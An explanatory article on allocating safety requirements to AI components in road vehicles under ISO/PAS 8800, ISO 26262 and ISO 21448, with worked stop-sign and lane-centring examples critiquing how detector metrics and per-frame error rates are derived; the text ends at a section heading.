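# Allocating safety requirements to AI components and justifying the choice of AI technology

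## What does it mean to give a safety requirement to an AI component?

A safety requirement is something that part of a machine must do, or must not do, to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices write these requirements after working out how the machine could hurt someone. They then assign each requirement to a part, such as a sensor, a circuit or a piece of software, which they call allocation. For decades, people designed these parts in full. Now a part may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, and allocation gets harder because nobody wrote that behaviour down.

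*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out the resulting duties for the car industry. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, needs less consensus than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and is hard to follow without them.

### How a requirement normally reaches a part

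Safety work on a car's headlights starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a function can fail, the situations in which the failure would matter and the harm that could follow. One entry might be that both low beams go out while the car is on an unlit road. Engineers grade that entry on three scales under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes these scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, the chance of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

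The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Milder combinations are labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good practice is enough. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the grades gives the same result. As long as every grade is at least 1, a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower is QM. Suppose the engineers grade the headlight failure S3, E3 and C2, because a crash could kill, drivers meet unlit roads fairly often, and most drivers could still brake to a stop. The total is 8, which gives ASIL B. If the engineers doubted that most drivers would cope, C2 would become C3 and the level would rise to ASIL C. For comparison, Abbaspour and colleagues put failed brake lights at ASIL B and unintended airbag deployment at ASIL D.

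The engineers turn the graded hazard into a safety goal, which is a requirement on the vehicle as a whole. Here, the goal is that the low beams shall not go out unintentionally during driving, and it is rated ASIL B. Nobody can build that directly, so the engineers break it down into narrower requirements. *Safety Use Case Example*, published by AUTOSAR, a consortium that develops a common software architecture for car electronics, shows how this works for a front-light controller. Safety goals lead to requirements on the system, and these lead to requirements on one electronic control unit, which reads the light switch and, through another controller, the ignition key. In an earlier release, AUTOSAR also sets requirements for the single signal that reports whether the ignition is on. The signal must get from sender to receiver (ASIL B), and the control unit must detect communication faults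 that could violate the safety goal.

At that level, a programmer knows what code to write, and a tester can corrupt the message and check whether the control unit detects the corruption. A reviewer can work back up the chain to check that the small requirements together ensure that the large one is met. Requirements lower in the chain also inherit the ASIL, which sets how rigorously each part must be designed and tested.

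### Which part is the AI, and which standard covers it

When a vehicle function contains AI, the encompassing system is the larger system that passes requirements down to the AI, and the AI system is the whole AI-based element inside it. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as an "item or element that utilises one or more ...", and an AI model as a construct that produces an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote both definitions with approval because the definitions include trained networks but exclude programs that only apply predefined rules, however elaborate. The European Union's AI Act has a much looser definition, which they think could cover any sufficiently complex rule-based system.

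An AI system has components, and not all of them are models. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, work through a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. The battery management system is the encompassing system, and the estimator is the AI system. The trained network, with its weights, is the AI model. If hand-written code cleans up the sensor readings before the network receives them, that code is an AI component but not an AI model. The distinction decides which rulebook applies:

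| Part | In the battery example | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle function as a whole, and its non-AI elements | Battery management, charging circuit | ISO 26262 |
| AI component that is not a model | Hand-written code that cleans up readings | ISO 26262 |
| AI system as a whole | Charge estimator | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI model | Trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 also applies when the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras, radar or lidar, as automated driving does. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that comes from the limits of a function that is working as built. The consultancy Critical Systems Labs summarises each standard as a question. Engineers ask whether they have correctly implemented the specified function under ISO 26262, whether the specified function is safe enough under ISO 21448, and whether they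 can trust the AI system's decisions under ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI, but its scope differs from theirs. It covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as ISO's own example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO 21448 does not apply there because the controller's function does not depend on awareness of the surrounding traffic. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which is done at the vehicle level under the two older standards.

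### Faults, bugs and insufficiencies

The battery estimator also shows why car makers needed more than ISO 26262. Skoglund and colleagues attribute its worst hazard to readings that are too low. The charger can then keep charging a full battery, and overcharging can cause thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature.

A low reading can have different causes. A memory cell might flip and corrupt one of the network's weights, which would be a random hardware fault. A programmer might have passed a temperature in Fahrenheit to code that expects Celsius, a bug that the standards call a systematic fault. Or the chip and the code might both be fine, but the network reads low because its training data came from new cells and this battery is eight years old. That is a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour although nothing is broken.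 Replacing the chip or reviewing the code will not fix it. The developers need data from aged cells, a narrower range of permitted use, or another part of the system that catches the error.

The line between a systematic fault and an insufficiency is not always sharp. If an annotator mislabels a batch of training data, the cause is a human mistake, like a programming error, but the result looks like an insufficiency because the code is correct and still gives bad answers in some conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole range of faults and insufficiencies in AI elements, but refers developers to ISO 26262 for hardware faults and classic systematic faults.

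Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that an AI component rated QM can still be relevant to safety. Engineers may be tempted to read QM as "not safety-relevant", but an ASIL grades only the danger from malfunctions. The paper analyses a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads while remaining responsible for the car. The perception software must judge whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts one, drivers let go when they should be steering. The ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation QM, on the grounds that the driver stays in charge. The ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, and a cause tree traced how a problem in the network's learning could produce it.

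The case is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The QM rating also depends on low exposure. At S2 and C2, the ASIL table gives QM only for the two lowest exposure grades, so a higher grade would give the part an ASIL. The case still supports the narrower point that a part with no ASIL can put someone in danger because of something it failed to learn.

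### Why the ordinary flow breaks down

The headlight chain ended in sentences that a programmer could turn into code. The requirement to "recognise pedestrians" can't be broken down that far, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is why a trained network is used at all. Labelled examples replace the missing specification, and there is no equivalent of the last step in the headlight breakdown, which went from a requirement on the part to a design that someone can check against it.

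Engineers often draw development as a V. The left arm goes down from vehicle requirements to parts, and the right arm goes back up through matching tests. Nolte and colleagues quote the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". They explain that careful design normally gives engineers strong grounds to believe a system is safe before anyone tests it, and testing then confirms or refutes that belief. With a learned part, those prior grounds are weak, so engineers have to rely on testing more heavily than the V intends.

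The errors also differ in kind, because a network can respond very differently to two inputs that differ only slightly, and it will be wrong some fraction of the time even when everyone has done their job. An unqualified "shall detect" would soon be violated, so the requirement has to be a rate over a stated range of conditions. For example, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, requires a detector to find stop signs in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. A single missed frame does not show whether the detector meets that requirement.

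Behaviour also depends on data. Retraining the battery estimator on a different set of cells makes it a different component, even though no code has changed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposal for assuring automated vehicles, finds that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work moves from the implementation to the data and tooling. Skoglund and colleagues hold that, for most AI systems, engineers cannot determine whether the model meets its safety requirements by inspecting it or using formal methods. This is perhaps slightly too strong, since Hawkins uses a tool with formal verification to find how much haze a detector tolerates, but that result covers only one narrow property.

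Nolte and colleagues think engineers blame machine learning for problems that come from driving on open roads. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, and that would defeat a hand-written driving program too. They do accept as specific to AI the opacity of the models, their sensitivity to small changes in input, and questions about datasets, such as whether the labelled examples cover the conditions of use. The battery estimator supports this distinction. It works in a far more contained environment, yet its network is still opaque and dependent on its training data. A pedestrian detector has both the problems of the open road and those specific to AI, and its developers will not learn which situations they overlooked from better training data alone.

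### The duties in clause 10

Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Selection of AI technologies, architectural and development measures", covers the design problem. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York writing for the British standards body BSI, restates the clause's requirements, four of which are central.

1. Developers shall justify that the AI technologies and methods they selected are capable of fulfilling the AI safety requirements. For the battery, they would have to explain why a neural network can do the job, when older methods count the charge flowing in and out or model the cell's chemistry.
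2. They shall allocate the AI safety requirements to AI components. The clean-up code might get the duty to reject impossible voltages, and the network a limit on how far its estimate may fall below the true charge.
3. They shall define sufficient measures to ensure that the components fulfil those requirements, and sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI errors that contribute to harm. The measures may be architectural (a monitor, a backup), developmental (better data, more robust training) or both.
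4. They shall support the effectiveness of the chosen combination by an argument.

The third duty has two parts, making the network's errors rarer and preventing the harm they could cause. More data from aged cells makes low readings rarer. A separate circuit that stops charging when the battery gets hot does not make the network more accurate, but it keeps a low reading from starting a fire. The clause requires developers to consider both, which implies that the network will sometimes be wrong.

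Other requirements apply alongside these four. Developers shall analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its internal elements. They shall also identify differences between the environments in which the AI is built and run. For example, a network trained on a large server may run in the car with lower-precision arithmetic, which can change its outputs. Developers shall use separate datasets for training and evaluation.

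ISO deliberately gives no number for "sufficient". It explains that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed process or product requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The clause fills about six of the document's 172 pages. An annex of about fifteen pages describes possible measures, but it is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. Developers must supply an argument specific to their project, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same component without either breaching the clause. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the vehicle standards, but concludes that the standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks.

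There is also a gap before these duties begin, because someone must first get the requirement to the AI system in usable form. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates and probabilities and assigned them to the AI component. The paper finds this assumption unmet for Level 3 automation, in which cars drive themselves in limited conditions and hand control back on request. Nolte and colleagues likewise see no method in ISO/PAS 8800 for connecting the vehicle level to the component level.

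### Status and successor

ISO published the document on 13 December 2024 and moved it to stage 90.92, "to be revised", on 10 February 2026. It remains the published edition. The replacement will be a full International Standard in several parts, and ISO registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements that hold for any AI technology, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO abandoned an earlier proposal for another PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March 2026. The clause 10 duties do not depend on any one technology, so they will most likely go into the new Part 2, but their wording could still change because ISO registers a project before drafting it.

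## How does a hazard become a requirement that can be tested?

A self-driving car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. Hawkins follows this hazard from the vehicle down to a pass mark for a neural network, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account of the same example. In both, a camera sends video frames to the AI system. Ordinary code cleans up each frame, and a trained network draws a box around every traffic sign and labels the sign by type. The results update a database of nearby objects, which a separate component uses to decide when to brake.

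### From missed signs to missed frames

The derivation starts with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest basing this limit on the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Neither account gives a figure, so the numbers here are illustrative. If engineers allow one miss per 1,000 miles, and the car encounters 500 stop signs over that distance, the chance of missing any one sign must be no more than 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

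The network processes each frame separately, though, and the car has many chances to detect each sign. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres a second, so it travels the last 80 metres before the sign in about six seconds. A camera running at 10 frames a second captures about 60 frames in that time. The decision component can wait for several detections before it acts, and the system architect specifies how many.

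The network must detect the sign while the car still has room to stop. Suppose the car takes one second to react and then slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. It travels 13.4 metres while reacting and 13.4²/(2 × 3) ≈ 30 metres while braking, about 43 metres in all. If the sign is visible to the network from 80 metres, that leaves 37 metres, or about 27 frames, in which to collect enough detections. At 43 mph, the car needs the whole 80 metres to stop. Hawkins bases the distance on the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road, but again gives no figures.

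Three safety requirements (SR) for the detector come out of this analysis:

- SR1: it shall correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the probability of detecting one shall be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

False detections matter because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The wording of SR2 above follows Paterson and colleagues. In Hawkins, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which a reader could take as permission for false detections in 99% of frames. Even the clearer limit of 1% allows a false sign every ten seconds on average at 10 frames a second. The decision component therefore has to wait for detections in several frames before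 braking, or check the car's GPS location for a known sign. SR3 is needed because a sign's position determines which traffic it applies to. Without it, a car on a motorway might brake hard for a sign meant only for traffic on the exit.

Whether SR1 keeps the car within its permitted misses depends on how the missed frames are distributed across signs. If the detector misses the sign in 3 of the 60 frames on every approach, the car will stop every time. But a detector also meets SR1 if it detects 95% of signs in every frame and never detects the other 5%, perhaps because they are faded. On the illustrative figures, a car with that detector misses 25 signs per 1,000 miles, when it is permitted to miss only one.

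Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way round this by defining a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause dangerous behaviour in it. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, and errors over several frames cause it to miss oncoming vehicles. For the stop sign at 30 mph, the pattern would be too few detections in the 27 frames before braking must start. A limit on how often that pattern occurs could be derived directly from the permitted misses, and the detector with the faded-sign problem would fail to meet it.

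### Who derives which requirement

Requirements SR1 to SR3 would make just as much sense for a hand-coded detector. This is deliberate and reflects two methods from the University of York that divide the work into a system level and a component level.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers safety requirements at the system level. Engineers begin with a safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole machine must behave to be safe in its surroundings. They then work down through tiers of design, writing requirements for the parts at each tier and checking that these preserve the intent of the tier above. They must explain why meeting the lower requirements would satisfy the higher one, not just record that they are related. SACE stops at the requirements for sub-systems.

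For a part that uses machine learning, engineers can continue with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS has six stages: scoping, machine learning requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It takes the system's safety requirements as an input and records the assumption that they are correct. Scoping produces requirements like SR1 to SR3, which don't depend on a particular technology. The next stage translates them into terms that suit a network, and must always produce requirements for both performance and robustness (performance when inputs differ somewhat from the training data).

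The guidance gives an example of how much this translation changes a requirement. A detector 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A further refinement requires the position to be correct to within 5 pixels. Experts then review whether the translated requirements would achieve the purpose of the original ones, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the results.

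The two methods leave the arithmetic to the engineers. In their literature survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) conclude that neither method gives detailed guidance on how to write machine learning safety requirements, judge them or trace them back to the system. Hawkins is a lead author of both methods, so this is largely self-criticism. Salay and colleagues describe the same gap in an earlier template for safety arguments. Its sample claims include that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it gives no reasoning to connect them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds the same problem in aviation, with no examples in the existing guidelines of safety objectives translated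 into performance requirements for learned components.

### Putting the requirements in the network's terms

The stop-sign example makes this translation with four standard measures. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. With TP for true positives (correct detections), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives (missed signs), Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the formulas as:

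- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and also reports 30 signs that don't exist has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 90/120, or 0.75.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels, the total is 2,000, and the IoU is 0.6. Testers count a detection as correct if its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5.

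The network also attaches a confidence score to each box, and developers choose a cut-off below which the car ignores detections. A lower cut-off finds more signs but usually lets in more false detections. Average precision sums up this trade-off in one number, which *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this number over all classes of object.

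Hawkins then replaces the three safety requirements with two machine learning requirements (MLR). MLR1 requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for detecting stop signs. Because stop signs are a single class, the mAP here is their average precision. The 0.90 figure has no fixed meaning until developers say how they calculate mAP. *USC* (2022), a paper on safety-oriented detectors, cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation. Some use a single IoU threshold, while a popular one averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and is much harder to score well on.

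MLR2 is that the detector shall reach the same score across a range of conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | none, minor, severe |

These levels give 1,728 combinations, and another requirement calls for data on every viable one. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 1,200 per type. Even if many combinations never occur on real roads, most of the rest will have very few images of a stop sign. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. It is also unclear whether the score must reach 0.90 within each combination or only on average. If only the average counts, a detector could meet the requirement and still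 fail badly on dark, wet nights.

### Can one score guarantee three requirements?

Hawkins describes mAP as a composite of SR1, SR2 and SR3, and says developers must justify the chosen limit against all three. A small example suggests that no such justification is available.

Take a test set with 1,000 frames that each contain one stop sign and 1,000 frames that contain none. Sort the detector's outputs from most to least confident. The first 900 are real signs, the next 50 are false detections in 50 different empty frames, and the last 100 are real signs again. Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.90, and about 0.95 from there on. The average precision is therefore 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.995, far above the 0.90 that MLR1 demands. The developers now have to choose a cut-off:

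| Confidence cut-off | Signs found (SR1 needs 95%) | Empty frames with a false sign (SR2 needs under 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the false detections | 90% | 0% |
| Below all outputs | 100% | 5% |

Any cut-off in between also fails at least one requirement, because the detector can't find its 901st sign without first accepting all 50 false ones. So this detector gets a nearly perfect score even though no setting makes it acceptable. The score also depends on the mix of frames in the test. Footage from real roads has far more empty frames. With 20,000 of them and the same 5% rate of false signs, the detector's score would drop to about 0.95, which would still pass.

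Checking SR3 from mAP is even harder, because IoU measures how well boxes overlap in an image, while SR3 limits the error in metres on the road. Suppose the network draws a box around a sign that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall, the most the AMLAS pedestrian rule allows. The IoU is 1/1.21, or 0.83, well above the usual threshold for a correct detection. But if the car judges distance from the apparent size of the sign, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at 73 metres, an error of 7 metres, which is about six times what SR3 permits.

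The mismatch is reversed for sideways errors. A box that is off by a third of the sign's width has an IoU of only 0.5, but for a sign 75 centimetres wide the error is 25 centimetres, well within SR3's limit.

To justify the limit, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues propose showing that an IoU too low for MLR1 also breaks the distance requirement. Safety depends on the converse, that every position error over 1.2 metres makes the detector fail the IoU test. The oversized box is a counterexample, because its position error is over 1.2 metres and it still passes. A lidar or a map could supply the distance instead, but then the evidence for SR3 would have to come from the lidar or map, not from mAP.

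In AMLAS, York's own guidance, Hawkins and colleagues also warn that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold value is rarely enough for safety, but they set one a few paragraphs later. The problem is therefore more with MLR1 than with the method. Developers could choose the cut-off first, then test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately at that setting, and use mAP only to compare candidate networks during training.

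Some researchers would change the measure itself, since some errors are more dangerous than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but plain recall counts both as misses. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, which measures how much of the danger in a scene the detector has picked up. *EPSM* (2025) reviews several such metrics, including one that accounts for an object's speed and type. These metrics reflect safety better than plain recall does, but good performance in some situations can still offset poor performance in others, so separate limits would still be needed.

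### Concepts that resist specification

A stop sign is one of the easiest objects to specify for a perception system, because regulations fix its shape, colour and wording. "Pedestrian" is much harder, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins call it inherently unspecifiable. In practice, the people who label the training images decide whether a person pushing a bicycle or a child on a scooter counts, and they don't always agree with each other or even with their own earlier labels. The survey cites an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time.

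Web pages are vaguer than road users, so the figure won't apply to driving. Still, even a small error rate in the labels matters when the requirement is 95%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score 95%, and a tester can't tell it from one that only just passes. Better labelling helps. Kulesza and colleagues made labels more consistent with a tool that gives labellers more structure. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

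Traceability, the ability to follow each requirement up to its source and down to the part that meets it, is the other weak point that Shahbeigi and Hawkins identify in their survey. A link that held for one version of a network may not hold after retraining. They found few concrete solutions. One group links six kinds of model in a matrix but gives no reasons for the links. Another would replace the lowest level of requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and its training settings, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider this idea too thinly described to evaluate. They favour attaching a satisfaction argument to each link, a short explanation of why the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. For the stop sign, the argument would have to explain why an mAP of 0.90 ensures detection in 95% of frames, but the counterexample above shows that it doesn't.

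Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki offered a partial answer to the specification problem in 2019. Engineers can write down some of what must be true of a pedestrian, such as how the limbs join and move, which a wireframe figure can represent. Developers can use this partial specification, for example, to check labels, guide training or reject impossible outputs while the car is driving. It catches only some errors, because a lamp post with a coat on it may satisfy every condition. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider the approach viable but say it is hard to decide how much specification is sufficient, and they expect monitoring during operation to cover what is left out.

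*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related kind of partial specification called a "perception contract", which assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of outputs that the perception system may give. SR3 resembles a contract in which the set is all positions within 1.2 metres of the real sign. With a perception contract, researchers can prove, for example, that a car will stay in its lane as long as the perception system's outputs stay within the allowed sets. Whether they do has to be tested, because the network and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof.

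### A derivation that starts from ISO 21448

Abbaspour and colleagues take a different approach for the hands-off driving feature described earlier. The AI must detect whether the car is inside the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the feature is meant to work. The hazard from their ISO 21448 analysis arises when the car is on a road close to a motorway but wrongly identifies its location as the motorway. They start with the requirement that the car shall use diverse sensing to make sure it is within the geofence, the virtual boundary around the permitted roads.

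From there they work through six steps, asking in turn what robustness, reliability and fairness require, what a safety analysis adds, which insufficiencies are foreseeable, and which measures on and off the vehicle could help. This produces nine requirements, several of which also apply to the system around the network. For instance, if the network's confidence that the car is inside the ODD falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The stop-sign requirements include no such response, because they leave it to the decision component.

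The numbers need the same scrutiny as MLR1. One requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 99% and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. The network must update its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two limits match only if a "false classification" means one unbroken episode, which could then last six minutes, long enough for a driver to let go of the wheel on the wrong road. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and propose tightening the thresholds, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, if tests show that too much risk remains.

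## How is a failure rate per hour turned into an error rate per image?

Neither account of the stop-sign example puts a figure on how often the car may fail. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, do so for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A trained network finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and a controller steers accordingly. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at 31 metres a second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The requirements run from the vehicle down to the network:

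- The vehicle shall stay within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours.
- Perception shall not misjudge the car's lateral position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the network finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.
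- The network shall reach an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. The mean squared error of its correct detections shall be below 0.66.

Perception therefore gets a little under half of the vehicle's budget. A centred car has 95 centimetres of lane on each side, so an error of 66 centimetres leaves 29 centimetres. Shahbeigi and colleagues treat 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers 44 metres.

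### A template for the requirement

A conventional requirement for the lane detector might be that, when lane markings are visible, it shall output their positions to the tracker. That leaves out how accurate the positions must be and how often the detector may get them wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a sentence template with a slot for each missing item. The entries on the right are illustrative:

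| Slot | What it specifies | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the operational design domain | On a motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | When the requirement applies | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | Quantity to measure | the lateral position error |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | Threshold | shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | Frames over which to judge it | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
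| Probability of failure | How often a violation may occur | with a probability of failure below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How firmly this must hold | and 90% confidence. |

The input number is the most useful addition, because it makes the requirement apply to a run of errors instead of an error in a single frame. The last two slots are less clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues use confidence to mean two different things, the share of the time the condition must hold and uncertainty about the requirement itself. The template also has no slot for the unit of the failure probability, which could be per hour, per frame or per run of frames.

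### The limit for a single frame

The network's budget is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show how they got this from perception's budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. They left the full derivations to a follow-up paper, which does not seem to have appeared by December 2026.

Let p be the probability that the network is wrong in any one frame. If errors in different frames were independent, like coin tosses, the probability of 143 errors in a row would be p¹⁴³. Setting that equal to the budget gives

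p = (6 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/143) ≈ 0.86.

A network could then be wrong in 86% of frames and still be safe enough. This result is absurd because frames taken a hundredth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so the cause of an error in one frame is usually still present in the next.

To allow for this, Shahbeigi and colleagues use what they call a conservative exponential growth model, with an amplification factor of 1.05 per frame, and report that p must be below 0.027. They do not print the formula. The following is a reconstruction that reproduces their figure. Suppose that the first frame is wrong with probability p, that the second is then wrong with probability 1.05p, the third with probability 1.05²p, and so on. The exponents 0 to 142 add up to 10,153, so the probability that all 143 frames are wrong is

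p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In natural logarithms, 143 ln p = −21.23 − 495.37. Dividing by 143 gives ln p ≈ −3.613, and p ≈ 0.027.

### Problems with the 0.027 limit

A probability can't exceed 1, but a value that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5% a frame reaches 1 at about frame 75 and would be about 27 by frame 143. If the value is capped at 1, the same budget allows p to be as high as 0.24. The published limit is much stricter only because the formula includes dozens of factors greater than 1, which can't be probabilities.

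The growth factor also matters more than the safety target. Changing the growth from 5% a frame to 4% would raise the limit from 0.027 to 0.053, and changing it to 6% would lower the limit to 0.014. Making the safety target a thousand times stricter would only lower the limit from 0.027 to 0.026. Shahbeigi and colleagues give no source for the 5%, so the limit that a developer would trace back to a hazard depends mainly on an unexplained assumption.

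They don't apply the growth model consistently either. A companion requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames in which the network reports no marking, whether or not there is one. From this they derive a limit of 0.798 on the probability of such a frame. The independence formula gives exactly that:

| Length of run | Limit if frames are independent | Limit with 5% growth | Published limit |
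|---|---|---|---|
| 143 frames | 0.862 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 94 frames | 0.798 | 0.083 | 0.798 |

Missed and wrong detections persist from frame to frame for the same reasons, so there is no obvious case for treating them differently.

The missing unit for 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ matters here as well. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 windows of 143 frames. If each window may fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network's failure rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 320 times perception's whole budget and 150 times the vehicle's. The true rate would be higher still, because a run of errors can start at any frame, not only at the start of a window. If Shahbeigi and colleagues meant 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the permitted failure probability per window would be only 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. The growth formula would then give a per-frame limit of 0.0255, hardly different from 0.027. Since changing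 the permitted hourly rate by a factor of 2,500 barely changes the per-frame limit, we can infer very little about the hourly rate from that limit.

The final accuracy requirement is looser still. Shahbeigi and colleagues state that an error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but then set the requirement at 0.889. They cite "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" but give no calculation. The new requirement allows the network to be wrong in 11.1% of frames, about four times the limit they derived. With p = 0.111, the growth formula returns a number with 79 digits. The tracker's ability to bridge gaps may well justify some relaxation, but someone has to calculate how much. Using validation results to set the limit is also risky, because the network's own performance then influences the standard it has to meet.

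A detector can meet the recall and precision limits and still miss the stricter accuracy figure of 0.973. Nearly every frame on a motorway contains a lane marking. In 1,000 such frames, a detector with a recall of 0.910 finds 910 markings and misses 90. At a precision of 0.995, it also makes about 5 false detections, so about 9.4% of its results are wrong. That meets the accuracy requirement of 0.889 but not 0.973. Its error rate would stay within 0.027 only if about 70% of frames had no marking. Any detector that meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the separate requirement of 0.889 is redundant.

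### Why an average can't cap the largest error

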